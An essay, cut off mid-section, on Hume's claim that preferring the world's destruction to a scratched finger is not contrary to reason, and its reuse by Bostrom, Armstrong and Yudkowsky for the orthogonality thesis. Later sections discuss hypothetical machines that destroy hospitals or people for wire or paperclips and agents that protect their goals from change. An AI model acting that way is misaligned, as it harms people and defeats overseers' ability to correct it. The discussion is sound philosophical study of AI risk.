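Hume denies that reason detects wickedness, so he has to explain what people are doing when they call someone wicked, whether a murderer or the man who would let the world end to save his finger. His explanation comes in Book 3, two paragraphs after the oak and the sapling. If you examine a wilful murder for the fact you call vice, he says, you will find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. You find the vice when you look into your own breast and discover "a sentiment of disapprobation" towards the murder. Hume concludes that when you call a character vicious, you mean only that your nature makes you feel blame when you consider it.

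Suppose a man dreads a scratch on his finger, correctly believes that avoiding it will kill everyone else, and chooses to avoid it. On Hume's account, this description of his mind is complete and contains neither an error nor a vice. For Hume, the vice lies in the disapproval someone feels when considering him. Hume compares vice and virtue to colours, sounds, heat and cold, which the science of his day took to be perceptions in the mind. He still thinks blame matters, since nothing "can be more real, or concern us more, than our own sentiments".

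A rationalist could object that the man does make a mistake, because he fails to see that his preference is wrong. Hume replies that nobody can be mistaken about right and wrong unless the two already differ. The man's mistake might be a further fault, but it can't be what makes his preference wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who defines wickedness as error, but it doesn't answer a rationalist who thinks wrongness is a fact in its own right, which reason discovers.

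### Whose blame counts

Suppose the man has a sister who adores him. She may feel little horror at his preference, while a stranger who reads about him feels a great deal. If vice depended on whatever each of them happened to feel, they could hardly discuss him. Hume raises this difficulty himself. He says that we sympathise more with friends than with strangers, and more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet we give the same approval to the same qualities "in China as in England".

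In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume answers that people correct their moral feelings much as they correct their eyesight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody says it has become less beautiful, because everyone knows how it would look from nearer. People likewise "fix on some steady and general points of view" when they judge characters. They set aside their own interests, ask how someone's character affects those who deal with him, and sympathise with those people, whoever they are. The sister and the stranger can both do this, and if they do, they will judge the man the same way.

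The correction may change what people say without changing what they feel. A diligent servant may stir warmer feelings in his employer than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but the employer doesn't call the servant the better man. Likewise, the sister can stay fond of her brother and still call his preference vicious. Hume also allows for "a certain degree of selfishness" because he thinks it inseparable from human nature, so he wouldn't blame a man merely for pressing his own side in a quarrel over a fence. A man who prefers the world's destruction to a scratched finger goes far beyond that allowance.

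Strictly, Hume blames the man's character, and the choice matters as a sign of it. This point is central to *Hume's Ethics*, a 2023 account that classes his theory as a form of virtue ethics. It follows that the man can be vicious even if he never gets the chance to destroy anything. Hume argues for the corresponding claim about good people, that "virtue in rags is still virtue". When someone's character is fitted to do good, we imagine the good it would do, even if he is locked in a dungeon. It also follows that a passing whim to let the world end would not count morally at all if it came from nothing lasting in the person, because Hume says that actions "not proceeding from any constant principle" never do.

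Hume notes that people say of this shared point of view that "reason requires such an impartial conduct", though they seldom manage it. He thinks that here too, what they call reason is a calm passion.

### What Hume wrote instead in his later books

The finger sentence appears in neither the second *Enquiry* nor the *Dissertation on the Passions*. The closest passage in the second *Enquiry* is in its first appendix, *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, where Hume says that reason can never account for the ultimate ends of human actions, which "recommend themselves entirely to the sentiments and affections of mankind". His example is a man who exercises for his health and can give no reason why he hates pain.

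The appendix keeps much of the thought in the *Treatise*. If reason can't account for hating pain, it presumably can't account for caring about the world more than about a finger either. But Hume has replaced a preference that nobody has with one that everybody has. He has also dropped the phrase "contrary to reason", and he adds that an ultimate end must be desirable because of its "accord or agreement with human sentiment", which the destruction of the world lacks. Someone who quotes the appendix instead of the *Treatise* presents a similar view of reason, along with the point that people's ends come from a nature they largely share.

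In the appendix, Hume also compares Oedipus, who killed his father without recognising him, with the emperor Nero, who had his mother Agrippina killed. Oedipus made a mistake of fact, so we don't think him a criminal. Nero knew exactly who she was, but revenge, fear or interest "prevailed in his savage heart". Hume says we detest Nero because we feel something he had hardened himself against, not because we see some relation he overlooked. This is clearer than anything in the paragraph about the finger, because Hume says both that Nero had every fact right and that he is detestable.

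In the fifth section, *Why Utility pleases*, Hume considers whether anyone could be wholly indifferent to other people. He asks whether a man out walking would tread as willingly on the gouty toes of someone he has no quarrel with as on the pavement, and thinks he obviously would not. However selfish a person may be, Hume says, he must feel "some propensity to the good of mankind" where his own interest isn't involved, and choose it "if every thing else be equal".

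That condition matters because the man with the finger has a small interest at stake, whereas walking round a pair of sore feet requires no sacrifice. Hume's example therefore shows that a person who cares nothing for others would be very unlike the rest of us, but it doesn't show that caring would outweigh the fear of a scratch. Earlier in the section, Hume concedes that news of the fate of whole provinces, though everyone wants to hear it, may stir passions too weak to have much influence on conduct.

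Hume uses a finger in almost the opposite way in the conclusion of the second *Enquiry*. Even if our generous feelings were "insufficient to move even a hand or finger of our body", he says, they would still make us coolly prefer what is useful to mankind over what is harmful. He needs only this much benevolence to explain moral judgement, and he relies on other motives to get people to act.

Millican, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, notes that scholars have traditionally attributed Hume's omissions from the second *Enquiry* to shortening and simplifying, though some now question that. L. A. Selby-Bigge offers a less flattering explanation in his introduction to Hume's *Enquiries Concerning the Human Understanding and Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1902). He says Hume "revels in minutiae, in difficulties, in paradoxes" in the *Treatise*, but writes "like a man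 of the world" in the later books. The finger sentence is a paradox, so this change in style could explain its removal even if Hume's doctrine stayed the same.

### Adam Smith's little finger

Adam Smith, a close friend of Hume's, asks in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) what a humane European would feel on learning that an earthquake had swallowed the whole of China. The man would express great sorrow and reflect on how precarious life is and how vain human labours are. Then, Smith thinks, he would go back to his business or his amusements as if nothing had happened. Lapham's Quarterly's *Sight Lines* reprints the opening of the passage.

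The man in Adam Smith's example would not sleep if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he will snore "over the ruin of a hundred millions of his brethren" (quoted in Adam Smith's Lost Legacy, 2014), provided he never saw them. Smith then asks whether such a man would be willing to sacrifice those hundred million lives to keep his finger. He answers that human nature is horrified at the thought, and that the world never produced a villain capable of entertaining it.

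Smith then asks why we don't act on the stronger feeling, if we feel so much more about our own fingers than about distant millions. He answers that "reason, principle, conscience" stops us, because benevolence is a "feeble spark" and too weak to overcome self-love. He also calls this conscience the man within the breast, an imagined judge who reminds each of us that we are only one of the multitude and no better than anyone else in it. Smith explains this too by comparison with eyesight. From where he sits writing, a landscape of woods and distant mountains seems to do no more than cover his little window, and he learns its real size only by imagining himself somewhere else. Someone who imagines viewing his finger and China from a neutral place can correct his sense of their importance in the same way.

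Smith doesn't use "reason" to mean Hume's truth-finding faculty, so his mention of it doesn't contradict Hume, though it seems to. A few lines later he says that a stronger love than the love of mankind moves us in such cases, namely the love of what is honourable and of the dignity of our own characters. In the last part of the book he also denies that reason could give us our first perceptions of right and wrong. He thinks that reason draws up general rules from many particular cases, and that feeling judges the cases themselves. He could therefore have accepted Hume's sentence as Hume meant it, since whether anyone would make the sacrifice, which is Smith's question, is separate from whether the preference would involve a false judgment.

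Hume and Smith disagree mainly about which feeling moves us to put others first, and Smith has found a weakness in the second *Enquiry*. Hume's spark of humanity explains why we step round another man's gouty toes, but not why we would give up a finger for strangers. Hume does describe other motives, though. In Book 3 of the *Treatise* he says that in most people all the kind affections taken together outweigh the selfish ones. In the conclusion of the second *Enquiry* he says that the habit of surveying our own conduct as others see it gives us a reverence for ourselves, which he calls the surest guardian of virtue. This reverence is very close to Smith's love of the dignity of one's own character. Smith's contribution was to see that a case like the finger needs this motive as well as fellow-feeling.

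Smith's passage may not be a reply to Hume. Both men weigh a finger against an immense number of lives, but Smith doesn't name Hume there, and he writes of an amputation instead of a scratch and of China instead of the world. He very probably knew Hume's sentence. McCulloch, in *Sketch of Adam Smith*, tells the story that the heads of Smith's college at Oxford came into his rooms without warning, found him reading the *Treatise*, seized it and severely reprimanded him. But the story doesn't show that he had Hume in mind when he wrote about China. *Adam Smith and the Chinese Earthquake* points to a different background, the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which happened less than a decade before Smith wrote. Smith also specifies that the man has no personal connection with China, so any sympathy he feels must come from news alone. On that reading, Smith uses the finger to show how weak sympathy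 is at a distance, and he could have thought of the example without Hume.

### Reid's complaint about words

Thomas Reid, who succeeded Smith as professor at Glasgow and led the common sense school of philosophy, published his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* in 1788, twelve years after Hume's death. In the third essay, *The Principles of Action*, he treats Hume's claim that reason serves the passions as a paradox that comes from using both words in unusual senses. In ordinary speech, "passion" means a feeling agitated enough to cloud the judgement, and reason helps decide what is worth pursuing. Reid argues that Hume reaches his conclusion by counting every motive as a passion and none as part of reason.

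When a man gives up drink because he wants to live to see his grandchildren grow up, his neighbours say that reason has overcome passion, and Hume says that a calm passion has overcome a violent one. They agree about what happened in the man's mind, at least as far as anyone could observe it, so Reid is right that part of the dispute is verbal.

This has limited force as a criticism of Hume, though, because he states his definitions. In the *Treatise*, he says that people call the principle opposing our passions "reason" only "in an improper sense", and in the *Dissertation* he separates a strict sense of the word from a popular one. Writers may use a word in a special sense if they say so and use it consistently. The open question is whether Hume's definition leaves out anything important.

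Reid argues that without reason we couldn't conceive of two of our ends, our good on the whole and our duty. To think of our good on the whole, we have to compare pleasures and pains over a lifetime, which an animal driven by its present appetites can't do. Once we conceive of these ends, he says, our constitution gives us a regard for them, and acting from this regard is what people have always meant by acting according to reason. Reid would therefore call it plainly unreasonable to prefer our own acknowledged lesser good to our greater, which Hume says is not contrary to reason.

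Hume can grant that it takes reasoning to form the idea of one's good on the whole, just as it does to form the idea of a pension. He would say that wanting that good is a separate matter, and Reid seems to concede this when he appeals to our constitution. Reid claims that only beings with reason can care about their good on the whole. To show that someone who didn't care had reasoned badly, he would need the reverse claim, that every being with reason must care about it.

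Reid's fifth essay has a better objection to Hume's account of blame. If approval were only a feeling, Reid argues, "that man acted well" would mean the same as "that man's conduct gave me an agreeable feeling." But the first remark is about the man, and you can disagree with it without offending the speaker. The second is about the speaker, so denying it accuses him of lying. The same goes for blame. Two people who argue about whether a man is wicked for preferring the world's destruction to a scratched finger are arguing about him, not about their own feelings.

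This counts heavily against Hume's statement that when you call a character vicious, you mean only that you have a feeling of blame. It counts less against his fuller account, on which we judge from a steady point of view that we share with others. The sister who calls her brother's preference vicious while feeling fond of him isn't reporting her present feeling, and someone could contradict her by arguing that she has misjudged how he would affect other people. But once they agreed on all the effects, Hume would say that only feeling remained, and Reid would say that their judgments could still be right or wrong.

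### Beings without these feelings

In March 1740, before Book 3 came out, Hume copied the sentences comparing vice to colours into a letter to Francis Hutcheson, the Glasgow professor who also based morality on feeling, and asked whether he had put the point "a little too strong". He also said he wished he could avoid concluding that morality "regards only human nature and human life". He explained that if reason settled morality, it would be the same for all rational beings, but only experience can assure us that their sentiments are the same, and we have no experience of beings superior to us.

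In print, Hume relies on how alike people are. He says in the *Treatise* that no nation or person has ever wholly lacked moral sentiments, and that only disease or madness could root them out. By his own standard, this claim covers only the human beings observed so far. He ends the first appendix of the second *Enquiry* by saying that the standard of reason rests on the nature of things, while the standard of taste comes from "the internal frame and constitution of animals". He adds that a Supreme Will gave each kind of being its peculiar nature. He doesn't say what taste, if any, creatures with a different constitution would have.

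Hume thinks that without pleasure and pain we would be largely incapable of desire or action, so a being that felt neither wouldn't prefer its finger to the world. A being with desires but no sympathy is a harder case. Human spectators could still blame it and call it vicious, since Nero's deadness to our feelings doesn't protect him from blame. But Hume attaches blame to characters like our own, and he denies that inanimate things can be objects of love or hatred, so it isn't certain whether his account of blame covers such a being. The being might also understand that humans condemned it and not care. Hume could call that a defect only by the standard of human feeling, and he offers no argument that would oblige the being to adopt that standard.

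## Bostrom and Armstrong on Hume as support for the orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considers a kind of mind that Hume does not discuss in his published work, one that reasons better than any human and need not share any human feelings. He writes that an artificial mind's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever. He thinks such a mind would be easier to build than one with human values.

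His short positive argument for the orthogonality thesis is that an intelligent agent can search for the best plan for any goal, much as a satnav that finds the quickest road to the hospital will find a robber the quickest road to the bank. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He then deals mostly with objections, and uses Hume to answer one of them.

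### The objection that Hume helps to block

Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is right and then do it. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a post on his blog, John Danaher lays out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs.
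2. Accurate moral beliefs move an agent to act on them.
3. Accurate moral beliefs rule out some goals.
4. So the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have those goals.

If this is right, a brilliant machine that set out to turn a town into paperclips would realise that doing so was wrong, and would stop for that reason.

Bostrom uses Hume to argue against line 2. He says Hume thought that "beliefs alone (say, about what is a good thing to do) cannot ...". If Hume is right, a machine could believe every moral truth and still make paperclips, just as someone who doesn't care about his garden can know that it needs watering and not water it.

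This is the Humean theory of motivation, and Bostrom supports it with a footnote citing Michael Smith's 1987 article, David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988) and Sinhababu's 2009 defence of the theory. Hume is not in his list of references, and nothing in the section refers to the finger sentence. Sinhababu defends the theory only as a truth about human beings, while Bostrom is writing about all possible minds. The narrower theory is still enough to refute line 2, which is a claim about every agent and so is false if people can hold a moral belief without being moved by it. It would still be an open question whether a mind like ours could become far more intelligent and stay the same in this respect.

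Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone, which is a slightly different claim, and Bostrom's bracketed example shows why the difference matters. Hume's case against the rationalists in Book 3 rests partly on the premise that morality does move people, so a belief about what is good to do is a very poor example of an inert belief to take from him. Hume would be more likely to reject line 1. He thinks people reach moral judgments through feeling, so a being without the right feelings could reason faultlessly and never arrive at them.

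Even if Bostrom reads Hume correctly, the theory only partly supports his thesis. It implies that learning moral truths need not change an agent's goals, but not that nearly every goal can be combined with nearly every level of intelligence, since some goals might be impossible for a highly intelligent agent for other reasons.

### Three ways to manage without the theory

Many philosophers reject the Humean theory, and Bostrom doesn't want his thesis to depend on it. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if the theory is false.

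The agent may also have a stronger, competing desire. Suppose that believing an act to be wrong always produces some reluctance to do it. A machine that runs a wire factory believes it would be wrong to melt down the beds in the local hospital, and it is reluctant to do so. But its desire for more wire is a hundred times as strong, so it melts the beds.

Danaher doubts that this could happen, because he thinks a moral belief gives an agent a decisive reason and so would motivate it very strongly. But a reason can be decisive without motivating anyone much. Plenty of people are convinced that they ought to visit their mother more often and still don't. To rule out the wire factory, a critic would have to claim that a moral truth, once an agent fully grasps it, outweighs every other desire the agent could have, which is a much stronger claim than that moral beliefs motivate to some degree.

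An agent might also be extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it. For example, a machine that negotiates for a mining company might predict better than any politician which villages will call a new mine unjust, how angry they will be, and what they would accept to keep quiet. It would need accurate beliefs about what people *think* is unjust, but it would not need any belief about whether the mine *is* unjust.

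In 2012 Danaher wondered how an agent could be good at getting what it wants without accurate beliefs about the world. When he returned to the subject in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), he found this reply harder to defeat. He compared it with Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection need not give creatures true beliefs, since a false belief can also help them survive. Bostrom doesn't need that comparison, which suggests that the machine would be wrong about a great deal, because the mining company's machine can be right about everything it uses. He needs only the claim that an agent can predict and plan well without knowing moral truths, if there are any. A critic might say that moral truths are like those of arithmetic, which any good enough reasoner will discover whatever it is working on, and Bostrom doesn't argue against this.

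Bostrom offers this as a way for his thesis to hold even if the Humean theory is false, but it is closer than that theory to what Hume says in Book 3. Hume told Hutcheson that we can't simply assume other rational beings share our sentiments. The mining company's machine is a rational being whose sentiments, if it has any, differ from ours.

The remaining possibility is a mind so alien that it contains nothing much like a belief or a desire. Bostrom suggests the neutral name "optimization process". Natural selection gives some idea of what he might mean, because it has produced wings and eyes without any beliefs about air or light. A far faster and more flexible process of this kind might push the world towards some result, and it would have no moral beliefs to stop it.

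Bostrom ends this suggestion by saying that it would work if someone could build such a system to pursue any given final goal. Danaher objects that this does little more than restate the orthogonality thesis. He is right, and Bostrom left the sentence out when he reused the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The omission doesn't repair the argument. A mind without beliefs would escape the objection about moral beliefs, but it doesn't follow that people could aim it at any goal. Natural selection, for example, only favours what leaves more descendants.

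### Parfit's man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

Bostrom then considers the objection that some goals are irrational in themselves, so no rational agent could have them. His example, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he cares about what is happening to him as much as anyone would. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday-Indifference and thinks it is irrational.

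Suppose that on Sunday this man has to choose when to have a tooth out. He can go on Tuesday without an anaesthetic, which will cause 50 units of pain, or on Wednesday with one, which will cause 1 unit. On Sunday he doesn't care about the pain he would feel on Tuesday, so he books Tuesday to avoid the slight pain on Wednesday. He doesn't think that Tuesday's pain will be less real or severe.

Hume would have to say that nothing here is contrary to reason, because the man makes no false judgment and resembles Hume's own example of someone who prefers his acknowledged lesser good to his greater. Bostrom doesn't take sides between Hume and Parfit. He says that even if the man is irrational, he could still be intelligent, because he could excel at predicting, planning and finding means to his ends.

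Bostrom states his thesis in terms of "intelligence", not "rationality" or "reason". He notes that some philosophers use "rationality" in a "normatively thicker" sense that includes caring about the right things. By "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He chose this sense because he wants to know what different systems would do, and a system that fails a philosopher's test of rationality could still have a great effect on the world. He makes the same reply about morality. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, an agent might lack the faculty for understanding them and still be superb at everything else.

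Danaher calls the reply about Parfit's man a "dubious definitional game". He suspects that anyone very good at prediction and planning couldn't stay indifferent to future Tuesdays, perhaps because the indifference conflicts with the person's other desires or with his belief that he will still exist on Tuesday.

The dentist example supports Danaher up to a point. By Tuesday morning the man will dread the 50 units and want to move the appointment to Wednesday. A good planner would foresee this on Sunday, but foreseeing it wouldn't give him any reason to care then about Tuesday's pain. He would be more likely to pay a large deposit that he would lose by cancelling, so that he would keep the appointment. His skill at planning would therefore protect the strange preference. Elsewhere in the paper Bostrom argues that agents in general have a reason to protect their final goals in this way, because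 those goals are more likely to be achieved if the agents still have them later.

Danaher's complaint does identify one of Bostrom's assumptions, that skill at finding means can exist without good judgment about ends. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* reports a contrary argument by Müller and Cannon, who point out that even humans can reconsider whether their goals are reasonable.

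Bostrom's "intelligence" is also wider than Hume's "reason". The woman who stays on the sofa with her toothache has nothing wrong with her reason in Hume's sense. A machine like her could know how to destroy the world and want to, but never act, whereas Bostrom is worried about machines that carry out their plans. Hume's "reason" is something like Bostrom's "intelligence" on the instrumentalist reading, but the resemblance is much weaker on the sceptical reading.

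### Whether Bostrom needed to keep his distance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom moved Hume from the main text to an endnote. He remarked that the orthogonality thesis may seem doubtful because it superficially resembles long-debated philosophical positions. He wrote that the thesis presupposes neither the Humean theory nor the claim that basic preferences cannot be irrational. Hume still has no entry in the bibliography.

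Most people who use Hume's finger sentence take it to mean that no basic preference, however horrible, is irrational. In his remark about basic preferences, Bostrom says that he doesn't rely on this claim. If a philosopher proved that it is irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, Bostrom could accept the proof and still think that a machine with this preference might be clever enough to act on it.

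In his 2014 post, Danaher says that Bostrom "wisely avoids" the Humean theory because it may be false. Danaher is inclined to accept some version of the view that moral beliefs motivate, but he thinks the matter is uncertain enough, and the risk great enough, that people should for now act as if the orthogonality thesis were true.

Other readers saw no need for Bostrom to distance his thesis from the Humean theory. One, replying to Danaher's remark in an online discussion of the book, held that the theory is correct and that Bostrom's distinction was trivial. This reader argued that a motive is strong or weak only in comparison with other motives, so saying that a strong desire could overwhelm a motivating belief amounts to saying that such beliefs motivate only weakly. The Humean theory would then be false, but close enough to the truth that the difference wouldn't matter. The reader also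 thought that an agent that plans well and lacks motivating beliefs is just what a Humean would expect.

Bostrom's replies do differ little from the theory, but he is trying to persuade people who reject it, such as philosophers who believe in moral facts that motivate whoever grasps them. These philosophers can't accept that no belief can motivate by itself, but they might accept that a machine could lack the beliefs that do. Readers who already agree with Hume can skip the extra replies.

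### Armstrong's "Hume, 1739"

Unlike Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute, cites Hume directly in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He first observes that intelligence has not given scientists a common morality, listing Darwin among the humane ones and Newton among the vindictive. He then quotes Bostrom's thesis and calls it analogous to "Hume's thesis about the independence of reason and morality", which he dates to 1739, but "applied more narrowly".

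The date fits Book 2, which contains the finger sentence, but Armstrong is describing the subject of Book 3, which came out a year later. Writers often date the whole *Treatise* by its first volumes, so the year is weak evidence of which passage he had in mind. The finger sentence is a poor match for his description because Hume is discussing passions in general there, not morality.

Armstrong's opponents also resemble the moral rationalists Hume argues against in Book 3, who thought that reason could show any rational being its duty. In a note to an online draft, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong says he is arguing against the instinct that "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". In the published paper he mentions Alan Gewirth, who tried to show that an agent can be consistent only if it respects other agents' rights to freedom and well-being.

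Still, Hume is concerned with where moral distinctions come from, while Armstrong claims that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any final goals, provided that the goals aren't too complex to use and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Morality might come entirely from feeling even if every intelligent creature happened to have kind feelings.

Armstrong describes his version as narrower because it replaces "reason" and "morality" with "intelligence" and "final goals", which carry fewer assumptions about value. By intelligence he means roughly efficiency at solving problems. By a goal he means, informally, an outcome that an agent reaches from very different starting points. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream wherever it begins has ice cream among its goals. Hume's passions are states that a person feels, however faintly, but a machine could have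 goals in Armstrong's sense without feeling anything. Armstrong's claim is far wider than Hume's in another respect, because it covers every possible agent and goals unrelated to morality.

Armstrong argues for the orthogonality thesis from what people or other designers could build, not from Hume's arguments. He sets aside the debate about whether there are moral facts because nobody can currently settle it by observation. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that collects as much reward as possible. It works with any reward signal its designer chooses, but no real computer could run it. Armstrong then imagines asking such an agent to design a smaller machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks that some goal is impossible for an intelligent machine has to say that even this designer would fail, and that a human society would fail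 even with a million years, enormous resources and a strong motive to succeed.

Armstrong's argument also covers a machine whose goal is to keep one finger unscratched at any cost to the world. Adam Smith thought that no villain capable of the equivalent choice had ever lived, but that doesn't affect the argument, because the machine's designers need not share its goal. In a footnote, Armstrong imagines a powerful and truthful being who offers people great rewards if they design the machine, threatens to destroy them all if they fail, and promises that nobody will ever run it. It is hard to believe that the engineers would find the task impossible only because the goal is monstrous. An opponent could still say that any machine intelligent enough would abandon the goal, but would then have to explain why AIXI, which never abandons its goal, doesn't count as intelligent.

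Armstrong admits that his arguments don't prove the thesis for machines that people could build. For those he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals very little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this switching between versions. It also objects to the name "orthogonality", which many readers take to mean that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. That claim is much stronger than the claim that strange combinations of the two are possible, and Hume's Book 3 doesn't support it either.

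### "A passion can never rationally be derived"

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, survey research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide range of tasks. After stating Bostrom's thesis, they credit Hume with the view that reason is the slave of passion and the claim that "a passion can never rationally be derived". They date this to 1738, which is slightly too early. They conclude that an AGI will use its intelligence to achieve its goals and won't decide that the goals are pointless. Designers therefore have to build in good goals, which won't appear automatically as the system gets smarter.

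The first half of their summary is close to Hume's own words, but the second half is not, and Hume's example of the fruit shows the difficulty with it. When I want the ladder because it will reach the pear, I seem to have derived one passion from another with the help of reasoning.

Whether this counts as rational derivation depends on how one reads Hume. An instrumentalist will say that it does, and that the statement in the review is false unless it applies only to final goals. A sceptic such as Millgram will say that the reasoning ends with a belief about the ladder, and that human nature then produces the desire. On that reading the statement is true of every passion, but Hume doesn't support the conclusion that an AGI will use its intelligence to achieve its goals, because reason doesn't require anyone to pursue their goals. Everitt and colleagues therefore rely on the sceptical reading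 for their premise and the instrumentalist reading for their conclusion.

The pear example is also a problem for the other part of their conclusion. When I learn that it is a sour cooking pear and stop wanting it, I have in a sense concluded that my goal was pointless. The review needs the narrower claim that reasoning can't overturn a goal that doesn't depend on a belief about what reaching it will be like. Hume's remark about ultimate ends in the second *Enquiry* is closer to this claim. An AGI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could learn nothing about them that would make its goal a mistake.

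Even if this narrower claim is true, a machine's goals could still change. Hume denies that people reason their way to new ultimate ends, but he thinks that passions change for many other reasons, including habit, nearness and sympathy with other people's feelings. A more vivid idea of someone's pain often makes people concerned for that person, without any argument. Learning more about people might therefore make a machine kinder if it had something like sympathy, but might not change it otherwise.

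## The Arbital article that quotes the scratched finger

Bostrom and Armstrong cite Hume for his general views about belief, desire and morality, but Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the finger sentence itself in an article on the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky is an American writer who has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He wrote the article for Arbital, a now defunct website that explained mathematics and AI safety. LessWrong, a discussion forum Yudkowsky founded, now hosts Arbital's articles and shares them with its sister site, the Alignment Forum.

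### What the surviving copies contain

GreaterWrong's copy of Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* names no author. The Alignment Forum lists the editors as "Eliezer Yudkowsky, et al." and shows 33 revisions. Of the latest ten, Yudkowsky made eight between 2017 and 2023, Rob Bensinger made one in 2022, and a user called Morpheus made one in February 2025. Yudkowsky therefore seems to be the main author, though other people may have written some of the text. The article dates from August 2016 or earlier, since a reader's comment links to a critique of it from that month.

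The article quotes the finger sentence in a section called "Hume's Guillotine", a common nickname for the idea that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. GreaterWrong's copy still had this section in August 2026, but it was unfinished. One sentence stops after "we need the instrumental convergence thesis that", and another ends at a comma. A nearby heading for arguments in favour has nothing under it, and some later sections contain only notes on what to write.

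The revision history shows the opening of the same section, but it runs added and deleted text together, so it is unclear whether an editor was adding or removing the passage. The article's main page on the Alignment Forum, last updated in February 2025, discusses the is-ought passage under another heading and doesn't include the finger sentence. Anyone who cites the article for that sentence is citing an unfinished section that isn't on the main page.

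### "Is", "ought" and an ordering

In the is-ought passage, which ends the opening section of Book 3, Hume complains about moral writers who begin with ordinary claims about God or human affairs and then slip into claims about what people ought to do. Yudkowsky's quotation ends where Hume says the change is imperceptible but "of the last consequence", meaning of the greatest importance.

*Reasonable preferences*, Moore and Gottlieb's notes for a Stanford lecture, also quotes Hume's next sentence, which contains much of the argument. Hume says there that "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", and he asks writers to explain what "seems altogether inconceivable", how anyone could deduce it from entirely different relations. Yudkowsky reports Hume as arguing that the deduction is impossible. Many readers interpret Hume that way, though his wording is slightly more guarded.

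The missing sentence would have suited Yudkowsky's argument, because he too treats "ought" as a kind of relation. On his account, to call going outside better than staying inside is to place it higher in an ordering, and "preferred", "good" and "prudent" work the same way. A factual sentence such as "it is sunny outside" involves no ordering. You can check it by looking out of the window, and if you know how sunlight warms things, you can work out that it will be warmer outdoors. To conclude that you ought to go out, you also need a premise such as "it is better to be warm than cold".

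What is better can depend on facts that you can find out without asking what is better. For example, it may be better to go out only because it is sunny, but you can check the weather first. Yudkowsky thinks the orthogonality thesis needs only this one-way dependence, so he can leave open whether Hume was right that no "ought" follows from facts. He also leaves open what the ordering of better and worse is. Hume's answer was that our sense of better and worse in conduct comes from feeling.

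### Hume's finger and the rest of the world

Yudkowsky goes on to apply this to the finger. He imagines an agent with two possible actions and describes them in purely factual terms:

1. Action 1 will destroy the whole world except for David Hume's little finger.
2. Action 2 will scratch David Hume's finger.

He compares these with the prediction that a sponge will get wet if you put water on it. Neither line ranks the actions. To conclude that action 1 is worse, the agent needs a further premise:

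3. The destruction of the world is worse than the scratching of Hume's little finger.

An agent that ranks actions by their outcomes can now conclude that action 1 is worse and will choose the scratch. Line 3 is the ordinary human ranking, the opposite of the preference in Hume's sentence. If you reverse line 3 and keep the other lines, the agent will conclude that action 2 is worse and destroy the world. So two agents could agree about every fact and still choose differently.

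Sparing the finger changes Hume's case a little. Hume's man presumably dreads the pain of a scratch, but action 1 would leave nobody to feel pain in the finger. An agent that chose it would have to care about the condition of the finger itself. Hume would probably find this preference even odder, but he would have no more grounds to call it contrary to reason.

Yudkowsky mentions that a rule could replace line 3. An agent that followed the rule "if one action destroys the world and another doesn't, the first is worse" could rank the actions directly from the facts. A critic of Hume could say that such a rule is part of reasoning well, like the rules people follow when they infer fire from smoke. The example shows that an agent needs either the premise or the rule to reach this ranking, but it doesn't show, as Hume claims, that an agent with neither would be reasoning perfectly well.

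### A machine that asks only factual questions

The same distinction underlies Yudkowsky's account of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the simpler of his two descriptions, the machine ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, and this ranking plays the role for it that "better" plays for us.

Yudkowsky thinks a deeper description is that the machine has no concept like "better". It calculates how many paperclips each action would produce and which action would produce a great many, and these are factual questions. It has no opinion about the value of human life, so it is not disagreeing with anyone about that when it takes a person apart for raw material.

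Yudkowsky finds this description useful because the simpler one, that the machine has its own values and is extremely intelligent, leads people to ask why it can't see that ours are better justified, and whether they really are. On the deeper description, the machine never considers justification. If it rewrites its own program, it picks the code that will lead to the most paperclips, and an observer would learn nothing about right and wrong from its choice. He therefore denies that the orthogonality thesis makes morality relative or arbitrary. He also denies that the possibility of such a machine implies anything good about paperclips.

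This is close to Hume on the narrow reading, since wanting paperclips, like wanting to save one's finger, is not a claim that could be false. But Yudkowsky's suggestion that the machine consists "entirely out of is-questions" leaves out how the machine uses the answers to choose an action. A machine built to make as few paperclips as possible could ask the same questions, get the same answers, and then carry out the action at the bottom of the list instead of the top. The two machines would differ only in what they did with the answers, and Hume would look for the passion there, because he thinks that reasoning directs an impulse without supplying it.

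### Whether a strange preference gets in the way of thinking

Directly after quoting the finger sentence, Yudkowsky restates it "in our terms". He writes that an agent scoring the world's destruction above a scratch "is not thereby impeded from forming accurate models of the world" or from searching for policies (ways of acting) that achieve various outcomes.

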